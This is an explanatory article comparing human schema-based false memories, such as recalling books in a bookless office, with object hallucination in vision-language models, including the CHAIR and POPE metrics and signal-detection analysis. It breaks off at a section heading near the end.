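# Schema-consistent confabulation in multimodal models and why plausible errors resist correction

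## What do schema, confabulation and object hallucination mean?

People who describe a room from memory sometimes report things that were not in it, and they tend to add things that such a room usually contains. Computer models that describe images make an error that looks much the same. Psychologists have studied the human error since the 1930s, and computer scientists have had a standard measure of the models' error since 2018.

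People and multimodal models can make similar errors about what a room contains. *Expectation-[in]congruence differentially impacts recall and recognition of object features* summarises a study by the psychologists Brewer and Treyens in which people who had been in a graduate student's office reported books there, although the office had none. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, gave a photograph of a kitchen to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023. Its caption correctly named the refrigerator but added an oven that the photograph's annotations do not support. Both errors were good guesses, because offices usually have books and kitchens usually have ovens.

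### Schemas

A schema is organised knowledge of what a kind of scene or event usually contains. The idea owes much to Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 had students read and retell a North American Indian folk tale. *Between the lines* recounts that their versions rationalised the supernatural parts and became more like a conventional English story. *Statistics of high-level scene context* gives the example of a kitchen schema, which brings to mind a refrigerator, a blender and a cutting board.

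A schema includes how objects fit into a scene as well as which objects are likely. The same article sets out five relations that Biederman and colleagues expected of a well-formed scene: objects rest on something, do not occupy the same space, are likely in that setting, are in their usual positions and have a sensible size. An imagined oven against a kitchen wall can satisfy all five, which is partly why it is hard to catch from the caption alone.

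This knowledge usually helps. Schemas support memory for expected objects, as *Exploring Object Recall in an Object-Rich AR Office Scene* (2026) notes, but they also produce false memories of expected objects that were absent. A schema-consistent error is a false report, by a person or a model, of something that fits the scene but is absent.

### Confabulation in the clinic

Clinicians use "confabulation" for false memories that a person produces without meaning to deceive. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* adds that patients feel sure of these memories and strongly resist correction. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage, who correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have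 four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He is sincere throughout, and his second false answer makes the first seem consistent with having four children.

Falsely remembering books in an office is closer to everyday false memory than to Henry's account of his marriage. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* points out that anyone can have a false memory, whereas researchers have mostly associated confabulation with patients. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) tested people with statements containing a wrong item, such as one in which Moses, rather than Noah, brings two of each animal onto the Ark. Even healthy people who know the right answer accept some of these. Both confabulating and non-confabulating patients had more trouble than the controls when the wrong item was close in meaning to the right one, but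 only the confabulating patients accepted unusually many statements with an unrelated item. On this evidence, accepting implausible errors marks the syndrome, since people without it also accept plausible ones. Some clinical classifications do count intrusions in a memory test as the mildest kind of confabulation, and this sense of the term is the closest to the error about the books.

### Confabulation in machines

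A model's false output is usually called a "hallucination", but several authors dislike the term. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They consider "confabulation" more accurate because it means a mistaken reconstruction shaped by prior knowledge, expectation and context. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, collect two further arguments for "confabulation": it is more considerate of people with mental illness, and it describes something healthy people also do. They concede that both terms are borrowed from psychiatry and anthropomorphize models.

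The case for "confabulation" is weaker for models that take images. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, prefer "confabulation" for text-only models but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognition, where a system turns a sensory signal into text and can insert words that nobody spoke. An image captioner also turns a sensory signal into text, so by that reasoning the established term "object hallucination" is a good name for a model's statement that an object is in an image when it is not. "Schema-consistent confabulation" adds that the error matches what such a scene usually contains.

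Using these terms does not imply that a model has a mind. De Boer and colleagues place the similarity between people and models in observable behaviour and hold that the underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally. Any comparison must also account for the fact that the person in the office study answers from memory, while the model has the image in its input the whole time. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue at length in *Machine Psychometrics* that testing a model with a psychologist's tools does not settle whether it experiences anything.

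"Confabulation" also has two technical meanings that nearly contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed may give a different answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for confident errors that no rephrasing, instruction or decoding setting corrects. An answer that is wrong on one seed and right on another is therefore a confabulation only under the first definition. "Hallucination" is also used inconsistently, and only 35% of the papers that Kim and colleagues audited define it as a confident or plausible error. "Schema-consistent confabulation" describes the content of a false report, whether or not a second question would correct it, so it follows neither technical definition.

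### How a vision-language model writes a caption

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. It has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, typically one for each small patch. The connector converts those vectors into a form that the language decoder can process alongside words. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls the connector a cross-modal alignment network. The language decoder, a large language model, produces the text, such as a caption.

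It does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At step t the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability:

p(token t | image, prompt, tokens 1 to t − 1)

Under greedy decoding, the simplest rule, the program appends the most probable token to the text and repeats. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and the caption ends when that token is the most probable. Because the model predicts this token the same way it predicts any other, training can make captions end sooner or later.

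The formula also shows how a false object can enter a caption, because the probability depends on the caption's earlier words as well as the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture that shows no fork. Given only the image, a classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Given only the preceding words, a language model ranked "fork" as the most likely next word. The captioning model, which has an older design than LLaVA, had relied on the preceding words. A co-occurrence prior is a model's learned expectation that certain objects appear together, and grounding is the dependence of its output on what the image shows.

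Models acquire these habits in stages. In pretraining, developers train the vision encoder on images and train the language model to predict the next token in large amounts of text. They then train the parts together on captioned images until the decoder can caption a picture.

Instruction tuning trains the model further on images paired with requests and good answers, so that it does what a user asks. Text-only language models generated much of this data for the multimodal models of 2023, and Li and colleagues suspect that the data introduced details that are not in the images.

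Preference training is the last step. It trains the model to favour better-rated answers over worse-rated ones, either by reinforcement learning or by direct preference optimization (DPO), which works directly on pairs of answers. The ratings may come from people, other models or an automatic score. Sandhu and colleagues, for example, paired a human-written caption as the preferred answer with the model's own hallucinated caption as the rejected one. They note that the human captions were shorter, so the same pairs also pushed the model towards shorter captions. The base model is the model before preference training.

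### Scoring a caption

The standard measure of object hallucination is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked objects of 80 kinds. A program picks out the object words in a caption and maps synonyms to the 80 kinds, so that "player" counts as a person. It then checks each against the marked objects and against captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Two rates follow:

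CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Neither rate registers what a caption leaves out. Object recall does:

Object recall = annotated objects that the caption names ÷ all annotated objects

*Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall alongside CHAIR to check that a model is not mentioning fewer false objects at the expense of leaving out true ones. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen has four annotated objects: a refrigerator, a sink, a bowl and a bottle. "Kitchen" is not among the 80 kinds of object, so it does not count.

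| Caption | False mentions ÷ all mentions (CHAIRi) | Any false object? (CHAIRs) | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kitchen with a refrigerator, a sink and an oven. | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | yes (1) | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| A kitchen with a refrigerator, a sink and an oven. The refrigerator is next to the sink. | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20 | yes (1) | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| A kitchen with a refrigerator. | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 | no (0) | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

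The second caption gets a better CHAIRi than the first only because it repeats itself. Such repetition is common. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found that in captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B and four preference-trained versions of it, 57 to 65 percent of object mentions repeat a kind of object the caption has already named. Lee therefore also counts each kind once per caption, which gives one false object in three for both of the first two captions. The third caption has a perfect CHAIR score but half the recall.

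On 500 COCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIRi of 14.39 percent and an object recall of 80.5 percent, with captions of about 90 words. Lee also tested the model on a second benchmark, AMBER, where its score on Cover, a version of recall, was 51.8 percent. Such figures depend on the prompt. The original LLaVA had a CHAIRi of 10.5 percent when Li and colleagues asked for "a short caption" and 18.8 percent when they asked for "a brief description". They also depend on the annotators, since an object that is in the picture counts as hallucinated if nobody marked or mentioned it.

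### Asking yes or no

The other common test, POPE, designed by Li and colleagues, replaces captions with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. An absent item in a test question is a lure. POPE draws its lures in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often occur with those in the picture. Li and colleagues call this last set adversarial, and it is the closest POPE comes to schema-consistent lures.

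Memory researchers sort answers to such questions into four kinds, and *VREX*, a toolbox for experiments in virtual rooms, scores people in the same way. "Yes" to a present object is a hit and "no" to it a miss; "yes" to an absent object is a false alarm and "no" to it a correct rejection. The POPE scores are ratios of these counts:

Accuracy = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all questions

Precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

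Recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Yes-rate = (hits + false alarms) ÷ all questions

POPE measures recall on objects named in its questions, so a model can have high recall and still leave most of those objects out of a caption.

On the adversarial questions, the original LLaVA answered yes 99.1 percent of the time. Its F1 was 66.98 percent, barely above the 66.67 percent it would have gotten by always answering yes.

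Signal detection theory separates what F1 runs together. It needs two rates, the hit rate H = hits ÷ (hits + misses) and the false-alarm rate F = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections). The function z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person or model separates present from absent objects, regardless of any tendency to answer yes or no. It is zero when "yes" is equally common for both. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence a "yes" requires. It is positive when the person or model is reluctant to answer yes and negative when they do so readily. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, applied both measures to 18 open models that had to judge whether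 two photographs showed the same animal, because accuracy alone does not separate discrimination from bias. Since z is infinite when H or F is 0 or 1, they first adjusted the rates slightly to keep it finite. The formulas also assume that the evidence for present and for absent objects follows two normal curves of equal width, which cannot be tested from one pair of rates.

A hallucination may thus come from poor sensitivity or, as Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest, from a badly placed criterion. Training can likewise reduce false reports by changing either one. It removes errors if the model gets better at telling present objects from absent ones, but hides them if the model names fewer objects or answers yes less often while its sensitivity stays the same.

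Three questions remain about errors like the oven in the kitchen. Which of the objects that a model wrongly reports follow from the statistics of its training data, and would a person add the same ones? Why do these errors persist despite attempts to correct them? Does preference training remove them or hide them, and how could we measure which it does?

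## Why do people report objects that fit a scene but were not there?

In his 1932 book *Remembering*, Bartlett describes how readers changed a folk tale without meaning to. They read "The War of the Ghosts" twice, then wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later and, in many cases, again after weeks, months or years. In their versions, canoes became boats and hunting seals became fishing. Bartlett concluded that people remember little of a story word for word and rebuild the rest from a schema. The review *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* credits these studies with starting the modern view that memory is a construction, and therefore open to error, rather than a literal copy of the past.

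Bartlett mostly gave examples rather than counts, so we cannot use his work to estimate how often people add something they expect. Readers are also tempted to improve a story. A room makes a better test because an experimenter can list every object in it and know which expected objects are missing.

### The office without books

William Brewer and James Treyens ran that test in 1981. They furnished a room as a graduate student's office, with a desk, chairs and a typewriter. They added unusual objects, such as a skull, and left out books, which nearly all offices have. Each participant waited there alone for about 35 seconds, believing the experiment had not started. The experimenter then led the participant to another room and announced a memory test. Participants had not expected a test, so they had no reason to study the office.

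Thirty of the participants wrote down everything they could remember. Twenty-nine listed the desk and the chair, but only eight listed the skull, which had been in plain view. Nine listed books, although there were none.

Other participants took a recognition test in which they read the names of objects, some of them absent from the room, and rated how sure they were that they had seen each one. A separate group, who had not been in the office, rated how likely each object was to be in such a room. Brewer and Treyens called this rating schema expectancy. Quent et al. (2022) summarise the result: memory for an object was positively correlated with its schema expectancy. Persaud, Macias and Bonawitz (2025), in *Expectation-[in]congruence differentially impacts recall and recognition of object features*, add that participants remembered expected objects better in both recall and recognition.

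The correlation may reflect guessing rather than better memory. Someone who had never entered the office could write "desk, chair, books" and get two out of three right. Such guessing raises both hits and false alarms for expected objects, so people may have used a looser criterion for reporting them, with no change in sensitivity. The study therefore shows clearly that people add expected objects, but it is only weak evidence that they remember expected objects better.

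Brewer and Treyens identified several ways a schema could affect what people report. It could direct what people look at, give them a framework for storing it, or mix general knowledge into their memory of the particular room. It could also guide how they later search their memory, or affect what they think is worth mentioning. Almost any of these could explain why people reported books that were not there.

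Some of the false reports are more than guesses. Lampinen, Copeland and Neuschatz (2001), in *Recollections of things schematic*, set up a similar office and asked people whether they "remembered" seeing each object they recognised, meaning that they recollected the experience itself, or just "knew" that it had been there. A person who is filling a gap with a guess should say "know", or nothing at all. The researchers tested some people in the same session and others after 48 hours. False "remember" judgements rose sharply over the two days, particularly among people who had not known that a test was coming.

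### From word lists to pictures

Furnishing an office for an experiment takes a lot of work, and each participant reports only a few objects that were not there. Word lists produce the same kind of error in minutes. James Deese devised the method in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). Participants heard lists of 12 words, all associated with a word that was not on the list. For example, one list included "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". When participants recalled each list immediately afterwards, they included the missing word 40 percent of the time.

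In a second experiment, with more lists and 15 words in each, the rate rose to 55 percent. On a later recognition test, people who had already recalled the lists accepted the missing words 81 percent of the time and the words they had heard 79 percent. They also said they "remembered" hearing the missing words about as often as the real ones. False memories of this kind can therefore form within minutes.

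Lists differ greatly in how often they produce false recall. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 of them. At least 60 percent of participants falsely recalled "sleep" and "window" after the lists for those words, but only 10 percent falsely recalled "king". Deese had already found that the main reason is how strongly the listed words are associated with the missing one. He measured this with separate tests in which people say the first word that comes to mind, and across his own lists the average strength of association had a correlation of 0.87 with the rate of false recall. An experimenter can thus use a table of associations to predict which error people will make, and roughly how often, without knowing anything about the individual participants.

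A word list has no layout, and "sleep" is a word associated with "bed", not an object missing from a room. In *Creating false memories for visual scenes*, Miller and Gazzaniga (1998) applied the method to scenes, which are more like the office. They showed people pictures of stereotyped scenes, such as a beach, with some of the usual items removed. People later claimed to recognise many of the missing items. Unlike the people in the office, they had looked at the scenes on purpose, so inattention is a less convincing explanation of the error.

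### Does a scene change what people see?

All these participants answered from memory, but the error could have started earlier, while they were looking. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, tested whether a scene affects how well people see the objects in it. They drew 42 objects on transparent sheets and laid them over 17 background drawings. An object either sat normally in its scene or broke one or more of the five relations of a well-formed scene. For example, a fire hydrant could appear in a kitchen, on top of a mailbox or in mid-air.

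In each trial, a participant read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw the scene for 150 milliseconds, too short for a second eye movement. A mask of random lines replaced the scene, with a dot where an object had been. The participant had to say whether the named object had been at the dot, and on half the trials it had.

The 96 students missed 24.9 percent of the objects that sat normally in their scenes and 45.0 percent of those that broke a relation. False alarms also rose slightly with the number of broken relations. As a result, sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.62 with no broken relation to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three. A normal object in the same picture as a floating sofa was no harder to detect than usual, so the odd object did not stop people from understanding the scene as a whole. Biederman and colleagues concluded that people grasp how an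 object relates to its setting quickly enough that this affects whether they can identify the object.

In 1998 Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson disputed that conclusion in *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?*. They repeated the original experiment and got the same result. They then changed the design to control for response bias, and the advantage of consistent objects disappeared.

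The problem is how the 1982 study compared hits with false alarms. When the named object was absent, participants said yes more often if it suited the scene. For example, they were more likely to report an absent frying pan in a kitchen than an absent truck. A fair measure of sensitivity for trucks in kitchens must therefore compare hits for trucks with false alarms for trucks. But 70 percent of the absent objects in the study suited the scene and 30 percent did not, whichever kind of slide participants saw. Hits for a hydrant in a kitchen were therefore compared with false alarms that came mostly from objects that suited the scene.

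In a made-up example, people detect likely and unlikely objects equally well, with a d′ of 1 for each, but say yes more readily when the object's name suits the scene. Combining the false alarms in the 70 to 30 proportion gives an overall false-alarm rate of 0.26.

| Named object | Hit rate | Its own false-alarm rate | d′ from its own rate | d′ from the mixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the scene | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
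| Does not suit it | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The last column shows a large advantage for objects that suit the scene, although the example contains none.

Hollingworth and Henderson fixed this in two ways. They matched the absent objects to the present ones, so that each kind of object had its own false-alarm rate. In their last experiment, they replaced the yes/no question with a forced choice between two objects, only one of which had been in the scene. Either both objects suited the scene or neither did, so a preference for likely objects could not help people choose. If people see consistent objects better, they should still have done better on the consistent pairs, but they did not.

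Response bias does not explain everything in the 1982 data. A hydrant is a likely object in a street, yet people had trouble detecting one that stood on a mailbox. The d′ was 1.70 for normal objects, 1.05 for objects in the wrong position and 0.61 for objects of the wrong size. Perhaps reading the name beforehand led people to look at the pavement, where a hydrant should have been. *The Scene Superiority Effect* (Yao, 2011) still reported new experiments on the wider dispute, and *Differential effects of contextual congruency on recognition and retrieval of perceptual details* (Suárez, Lara and Ciria, 2026) cites a series of studies in which a fitting scene made people faster and more accurate at identifying objects.

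Being more willing to say yes to ovens in kitchens is enough to make people report an oven they did not see.

Memory researchers have had nearly the same argument about word lists. Miller and Wolford (1999) included the critical word in some lists so that they could measure hits as well as false alarms for it, and argued that people set a lower criterion for words related to a list. Wixted and Stretch (2000) replied that the data could not establish this. Hearing "bed" and "rest" might make "sleep" feel more familiar whether or not it was on the list. If the added familiarity is the same in both cases, hits and false alarms rise exactly as they would with a lower criterion, and d′ and c come out the same. A shift in c could therefore occur because people answer more loosely or because the absent thing feels familiar to them. The many "remember" judgements favour the second explanation.

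### Two accounts of the false report

One account, whose best-known version is Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people store two things when they look at a room. The verbatim trace holds particulars, such as the colour of the chair, and the gist holds the meaning, here that the room was an academic's office. The verbatim trace fades faster, so people asked about the room later rely increasingly on the gist, and books fit the gist of an office very well. This explains why false "remember" judgements rise after two days and why the errors are seldom bizarre. But it does not quantify how far a memory should move towards what is typical.

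Pernille Hemmer and Mark Steyvers offered an account in 2009 that does. They treat remembering as an estimate from two sources of information, a noisy trace of the event and prior knowledge of what such things are usually like. In their experiments people studied pictures of fruit and vegetables in various sizes and later reproduced the sizes from memory. The answers moved towards the usual size of the object in question. If both sources follow normal curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

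remembered size = w × trace + (1 − w) × usual size

w = σ²(prior) ÷ [σ²(prior) + σ²(trace)]

Here σ²(prior) is the variance of sizes in the world and σ²(trace) is the variance of the noise in memory. Suppose apples are usually 8 cm across, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and a person's memory trace of one apple is 10 cm. If the noise in the trace also has a standard deviation of 1 cm, w is 0.5 and the best answer is 9 cm. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles to 2 cm after a week, w falls to 0.2 and the best answer is 8.4 cm. The estimate is biased, but over many apples it has a smaller average squared error than the raw trace.

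The same reasoning covers objects that are either present or absent, with odds in place of sizes:

odds that it was there = odds for such a room × (probability of this trace if it was there ÷ probability of this trace if it was not)

If nine offices in ten have books, the prior odds that an office has them are 9 to 1. Suppose a person's vague memory of the shelves is three times as likely if there were no books as if there were. The odds fall to 3 to 1, which still makes books 75 percent likely. By this rule, the person is right to report books even though the memory is evidence against them.

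Signal detection theory turns this into a prediction about false alarms. A person who wants to make as few errors as possible should set the criterion at

c = −ln(prior odds) ÷ d′

so the prior moves the criterion further when memory is poor. The table gives the false-alarm rates that follow for an absent object that is common in offices and for one that is rare there.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Absent object that 9 in 10 offices have | Absent object that 1 in 10 offices have |
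|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 2% |
| 1 | 96% | less than 1% |

People are unlikely to set their criterion as exactly as these calculations assume. Still, the calculations show how fading memory can make plausible errors much more common while implausible ones stay rare, which would fit the rise in false "remember" judgements that Lampinen and colleagues found after 48 hours. The errors are rational in the sense that the rule behind them is right on average in ordinary offices, though Brewer and Treyens chose an unusual one.

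The two accounts are compatible, since a gist could supply the prior. The Bayesian account is easier to test, because researchers can measure the prior separately by asking people who never saw the room what they would expect to find there. Its weak point is its claim of optimality, because researchers who fit the prior or the noise to the same answers the model is supposed to explain can make almost any pull towards the typical look optimal.

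### When odd objects win

People remembered the skull poorly in the office study, but Quent et al. contrast that study with three later ones, including that of Lampinen and colleagues, in which people remembered atypical objects better than typical ones. Surprising objects draw attention, which makes the memory trace more precise. In the formula above, a more precise trace has a smaller σ²(trace) and gets more weight, so the prior expectation that offices do not have skulls matters less.

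People may also be less likely to falsely remember odd objects. Lew and Howe point to people's beliefs about their own memory. Anyone would expect to remember a skull in an office, so having no memory of one is good evidence that there was none. But few people notice books in an office, so having no memory of them is poor evidence that they were absent.

The SLIMM framework (short for schema-linked interactions between medial prefrontal and medial temporal lobes) proposes that expected and surprising objects both have an advantage in memory, through different brain systems. In this account, the medial prefrontal cortex quickly fits expected things into existing knowledge, while surprise leads the hippocampus and nearby regions to store a snapshot of the whole event. Memory plotted against expectedness should then form a U, with the worst memory for things that are neither expected nor surprising.

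Quent et al. looked for the U-shaped pattern in a virtual kitchen, where a kettle might stand on the counter, on a table or on top of a rubbish bin. Participants later had to choose the right location from alternatives that were equally expected, so a general preference for likely answers could not help them, as in Hollingworth and Henderson's last experiment. The U-shaped pattern appeared, but studies without that control often do not find it. In an earlier experiment by van Kesteren and colleagues, people remembered chalk with a classroom best, a pen with a taxi rank less well and a soup ladle with a tennis court worst. But someone who sees the chalk again can think of a classroom, which may bring back the picture, while a ladle does not bring a tennis court to mind.

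Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*, tested both kinds of memory in the same people. Across four experiments, 138 students looked at up to 200 scenes, each with one added object, and rated the object on a four-step scale from highly expected to highly surprising. They later saw objects on their own and said whether each was old or new. The new objects also suited one of the scenes, so participants could not tell old from new just by thinking of a suitable scene. For the old objects, participants also said whether they had found each one expected or surprising, which tested source memory.

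Only expected objects had an advantage in recognition, mostly because people recollected them. Source memory followed a U-shaped curve, with better memory for expected and surprising objects than for those in between. SLIMM had predicted a U-shaped curve for recognition and an advantage in source memory for surprising objects only. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that people mentally tag an object as "expected" or "surprising" when they first see it and can later retrieve a strong tag. When the tag is weak, they rely on what suits the scene, which helps with expected objects.

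Recognising that there was a lamp is also different from remembering which lamp it was. Suárez and colleagues had 104 people judge whether objects belonged in indoor scenes. They then showed them the same objects, similar-looking ones and new ones, and asked for the answer "old", "similar" or "new". Two scores separate the kinds of memory:

Recognition = share of old objects called "old" − share of new objects called "old"

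Detail = share of similar objects called "similar" − share of new objects called "similar"

People recognised objects better if they had seen them in a fitting scene. The detail score was the same for fitting and unfitting objects.

The form of the question also affects how much people rely on a schema. Persaud and colleagues varied the colours of familiar things, so that a banana could be typical yellow, orange-yellow or purple. In one test, people reproduced the colour on a colour wheel. As Suárez and colleagues summarise the findings, people recalled expected colours better but recognised expected and unexpected ones equally well. Schemas influence recall more because people must produce an answer themselves, and the usual colour comes to mind first.

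A schema can even make memory for detail worse. In *Mental Schemas Hamper Memory Storage of Goal-Irrelevant Information*, Sweegers, Coleman and colleagues (2015) taught 48 people rules that linked types of face to homes, for example that stout faces without headwear go with the caravan. The participants then learned the homes of 72 new faces, half of which followed the rules. On average, they matched 34.7 of the 36 rule-following faces to the correct home, and 28.2 of the others. But in a surprise test of the faces themselves, they correctly called only 16.7 of the rule-following faces "old", against 21.6 of the others. They had little reason to study a face when they could work out its home from the rule.

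Odd objects do not always leave more detailed memories. In *Disrupted object-scene semantics boost scene recall but diminish object recall*, Bainbridge, Kwok and Baker showed 30 people 12 photographs for ten seconds each. Half the photographs contained an object that did not belong, such as a beach ball in a laboratory. About six minutes later, the participants drew the photographs they could remember. They drew more of the photographs that had an odd object, but those drawings contained less detail about the objects. Participants had looked longest at the odd objects, but their looking time did not predict what they recalled.

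People made a different kind of error with the odd objects, recalling them in the wrong picture. They had really seen these objects, whereas the people who reported books had the right room but added something that was never in it.

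## Why do schema-consistent false memories survive warnings and feedback?

The people in the office study got no warning that they might remember books that weren't in the room. Such a warning seems the obvious remedy, and psychologists began testing it soon after Roediger and McDermott revived the word-list method.

In *Remembering words not presented in lists*, Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997) studied how people falsely recognise a missing word that links the words in a list. They told one group nothing about this illusion, urged another to avoid false alarms of every kind, and warned a third specifically about the missing word. The third group accepted fewer missing words than either of the others but still made many false recognitions. When people in that group accepted a missing word, they said they "remembered" it as often as they did words they had studied.

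McDermott and Roediger (1998), in *Attempting to Avoid Illusory Memories*, included the linking word in half of the lists, so people could no longer do well by rejecting any word that summed up a list. The researchers explained the illusion, told people to pay attention to whether the linking word occurred, and tested them on a single word straight after each 15-word list. The warning weakened the illusion, but people were still poor at the task.

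### Better memory or a stricter criterion?

A warning could help people tell studied words from words that weren't on the list, or it could just make them say "old" less often. Heit, Brockdorff and Lamberts (2004) measured both effects in *Strategic processes in false recognition memory*. Forty students studied lists that mixed words from eight themes in random order. In the test, they had to respond as soon as they heard a tone, which sounded between 200 and 1,100 milliseconds after each word appeared.

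At the earliest tone, students accepted missing words almost as often as studied ones. With more time, they distinguished the two somewhat better, which suggests that the error arises quickly and that slower checking corrects part of it. The warning did not improve this checking. Warned students said "old" less often to studied, missing and unrelated words, so their criterion (c) rose while their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. A second experiment with shorter lists gave the same result. Even for lists whose missing word is easy to guess, the warning did not raise d′, which was 0.33 without a warning and 0.28 with one in the first experiment, and 0.37 and 0.36 in the second.

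That is hard to reconcile with Gallo and colleagues' finding that specific warnings work better than general ones. How the words are presented may explain the difference. When a list has a single theme, a warned person can guess "sleep" partway through and notice that it never appears. This is much harder when eight themes are mixed together. A warning given after the list cannot help people notice the missing word during it, and *Understanding Older Adults' Memory Distortion in the Light of Stereotype Threat* describes such late warnings as a way to reduce response bias, so that researchers can study the "genuine" false memories that remain.

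Many false memories remain even after a warning. *False alarms about false memories* disputes the claim that a loose criterion explains false recognition. It points out that false recognition stays high even when fully informed people use a very strict criterion.

### Studying the list again

Repetition works better than a late warning. *Escape from illusion* (Dodson, Koutstaal and Schacter, 2000) reviews an experiment by McDermott in which people studied and recalled the same words five times. Correct recall rose from about 40 to nearly 80 percent. False recall of the missing words fell from 57 percent but was still 32 percent after the fifth round.

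Adding a warning removed most of the remaining errors in young adults. Watson, McDermott and Balota (2004), in *Attempting to avoid false memories in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott paradigm*, had young and older adults study a list of 60 words in five rounds. The words were grouped around four others that were missing from the list. Young adults who were warned had almost stopped recalling the missing words by the second round. The warning also helped older adults in the first round, but their false recall did not fall further in the other four.

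Dodson and colleagues give two possible reasons why repetition helps. Someone who wrongly recalled "sleep" may notice during the next presentation that it is not on the list, and remember that. Alternatively, each round may add detail to the memory of the real words, which makes the missing one seem less like them. Both explanations depend on remembering specific details. Studying words for their meaning improves memory for the list, but it leaves false recall unchanged or raises it. When Arndt and Hirshman increased the number of related words from four to 16, correct recognition rose from 58 to 61 percent and false recognition rose from 41 to 67 percent.

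Repetition also gives people another look at the evidence. A vision-language model gets one too when it checks its own caption, but someone recalling an office from memory does not.

### Asking where a memory came from

Source monitoring means working out where a memory came from, for example whether you saw something, read about it or imagined it. People do not always do this unless the question requires it. In an experiment that Dodson and colleagues describe, people studied pictures of things such as cars and cats, and took a test three days later. Those who could answer only "old" or "new" often called new pictures of cats "old". Those who had to choose between "old and identical", "new but related" and "new and unrelated" made this mistake less often. Similarly, in eyewitness experiments, people who see a stop sign and later read about a yield sign are less likely to confuse the two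 if they have to say whether they saw or read about each item.

The same approach, asking people where a memory came from, does little to reduce false memories of word lists. It helps only if memories from different sources feel different, and people describe their false memories of "sleep" as very similar to their memories of words that were on the list. The false memories include slightly less detail about sounds, feelings and reactions, but the differences are too small to tell the two apart reliably.

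### Why checking finds nothing wrong

When people are asked whether the office had books, nothing seems out of place because books fit their general memory of the room. The Moses statements show how much checking depends on a mismatch. Healthy people usually catch a name unrelated to the Ark but often miss Moses in place of Noah. Because the statement supplies the answer, they hardly need to search their memory and only have to judge what they read. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* therefore attributes confabulating patients' acceptance of unrelated names to a failure of the checking that follows retrieval.

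The details that could expose the error also fade before the gist does. *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* reports that delay has opposite effects on true and false recognition. False recognition occurred even in an immediate test, and three seconds of a distracting task clearly increased it.

The person must then decide where the idea of books came from. Memories don't reliably include their source, so people infer it from how vivid a memory is, how easily it comes to mind and how plausible it seems. Books in an office come to mind easily and are plausible.

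People usually need to recall something incompatible with a plausible idea to reject it confidently. Dodson and colleagues give the example of the cartoonist Garry Trudeau, who for years remembered friends and family calling in concern when they learned of his Vietnam draft number. He doubted the memory only after he asked the supposed callers and none of them remembered calling. He then concluded that he had been out having beers that night. Most people who falsely remember books in an office have no conflicting memory, because people don't store the experience of not seeing books.

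People can still use the absence of a memory to reject a false one if they would expect to remember the real thing vividly, as with the skull in the office. *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults* found substantially less false recognition when people studied pictures along with the words. They could reason that they would remember the picture if they had seen it, a rule psychologists call the distinctiveness heuristic. Having people produce the words themselves also reduces false recognition. In *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, people who generated the words falsely recognised 32 percent of related words they had not studied, against 43 percent for people who read them. The data suggested that less false information had entered memory and that people checked it better, but neither change was statistically clear.

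### When other people suggest the object

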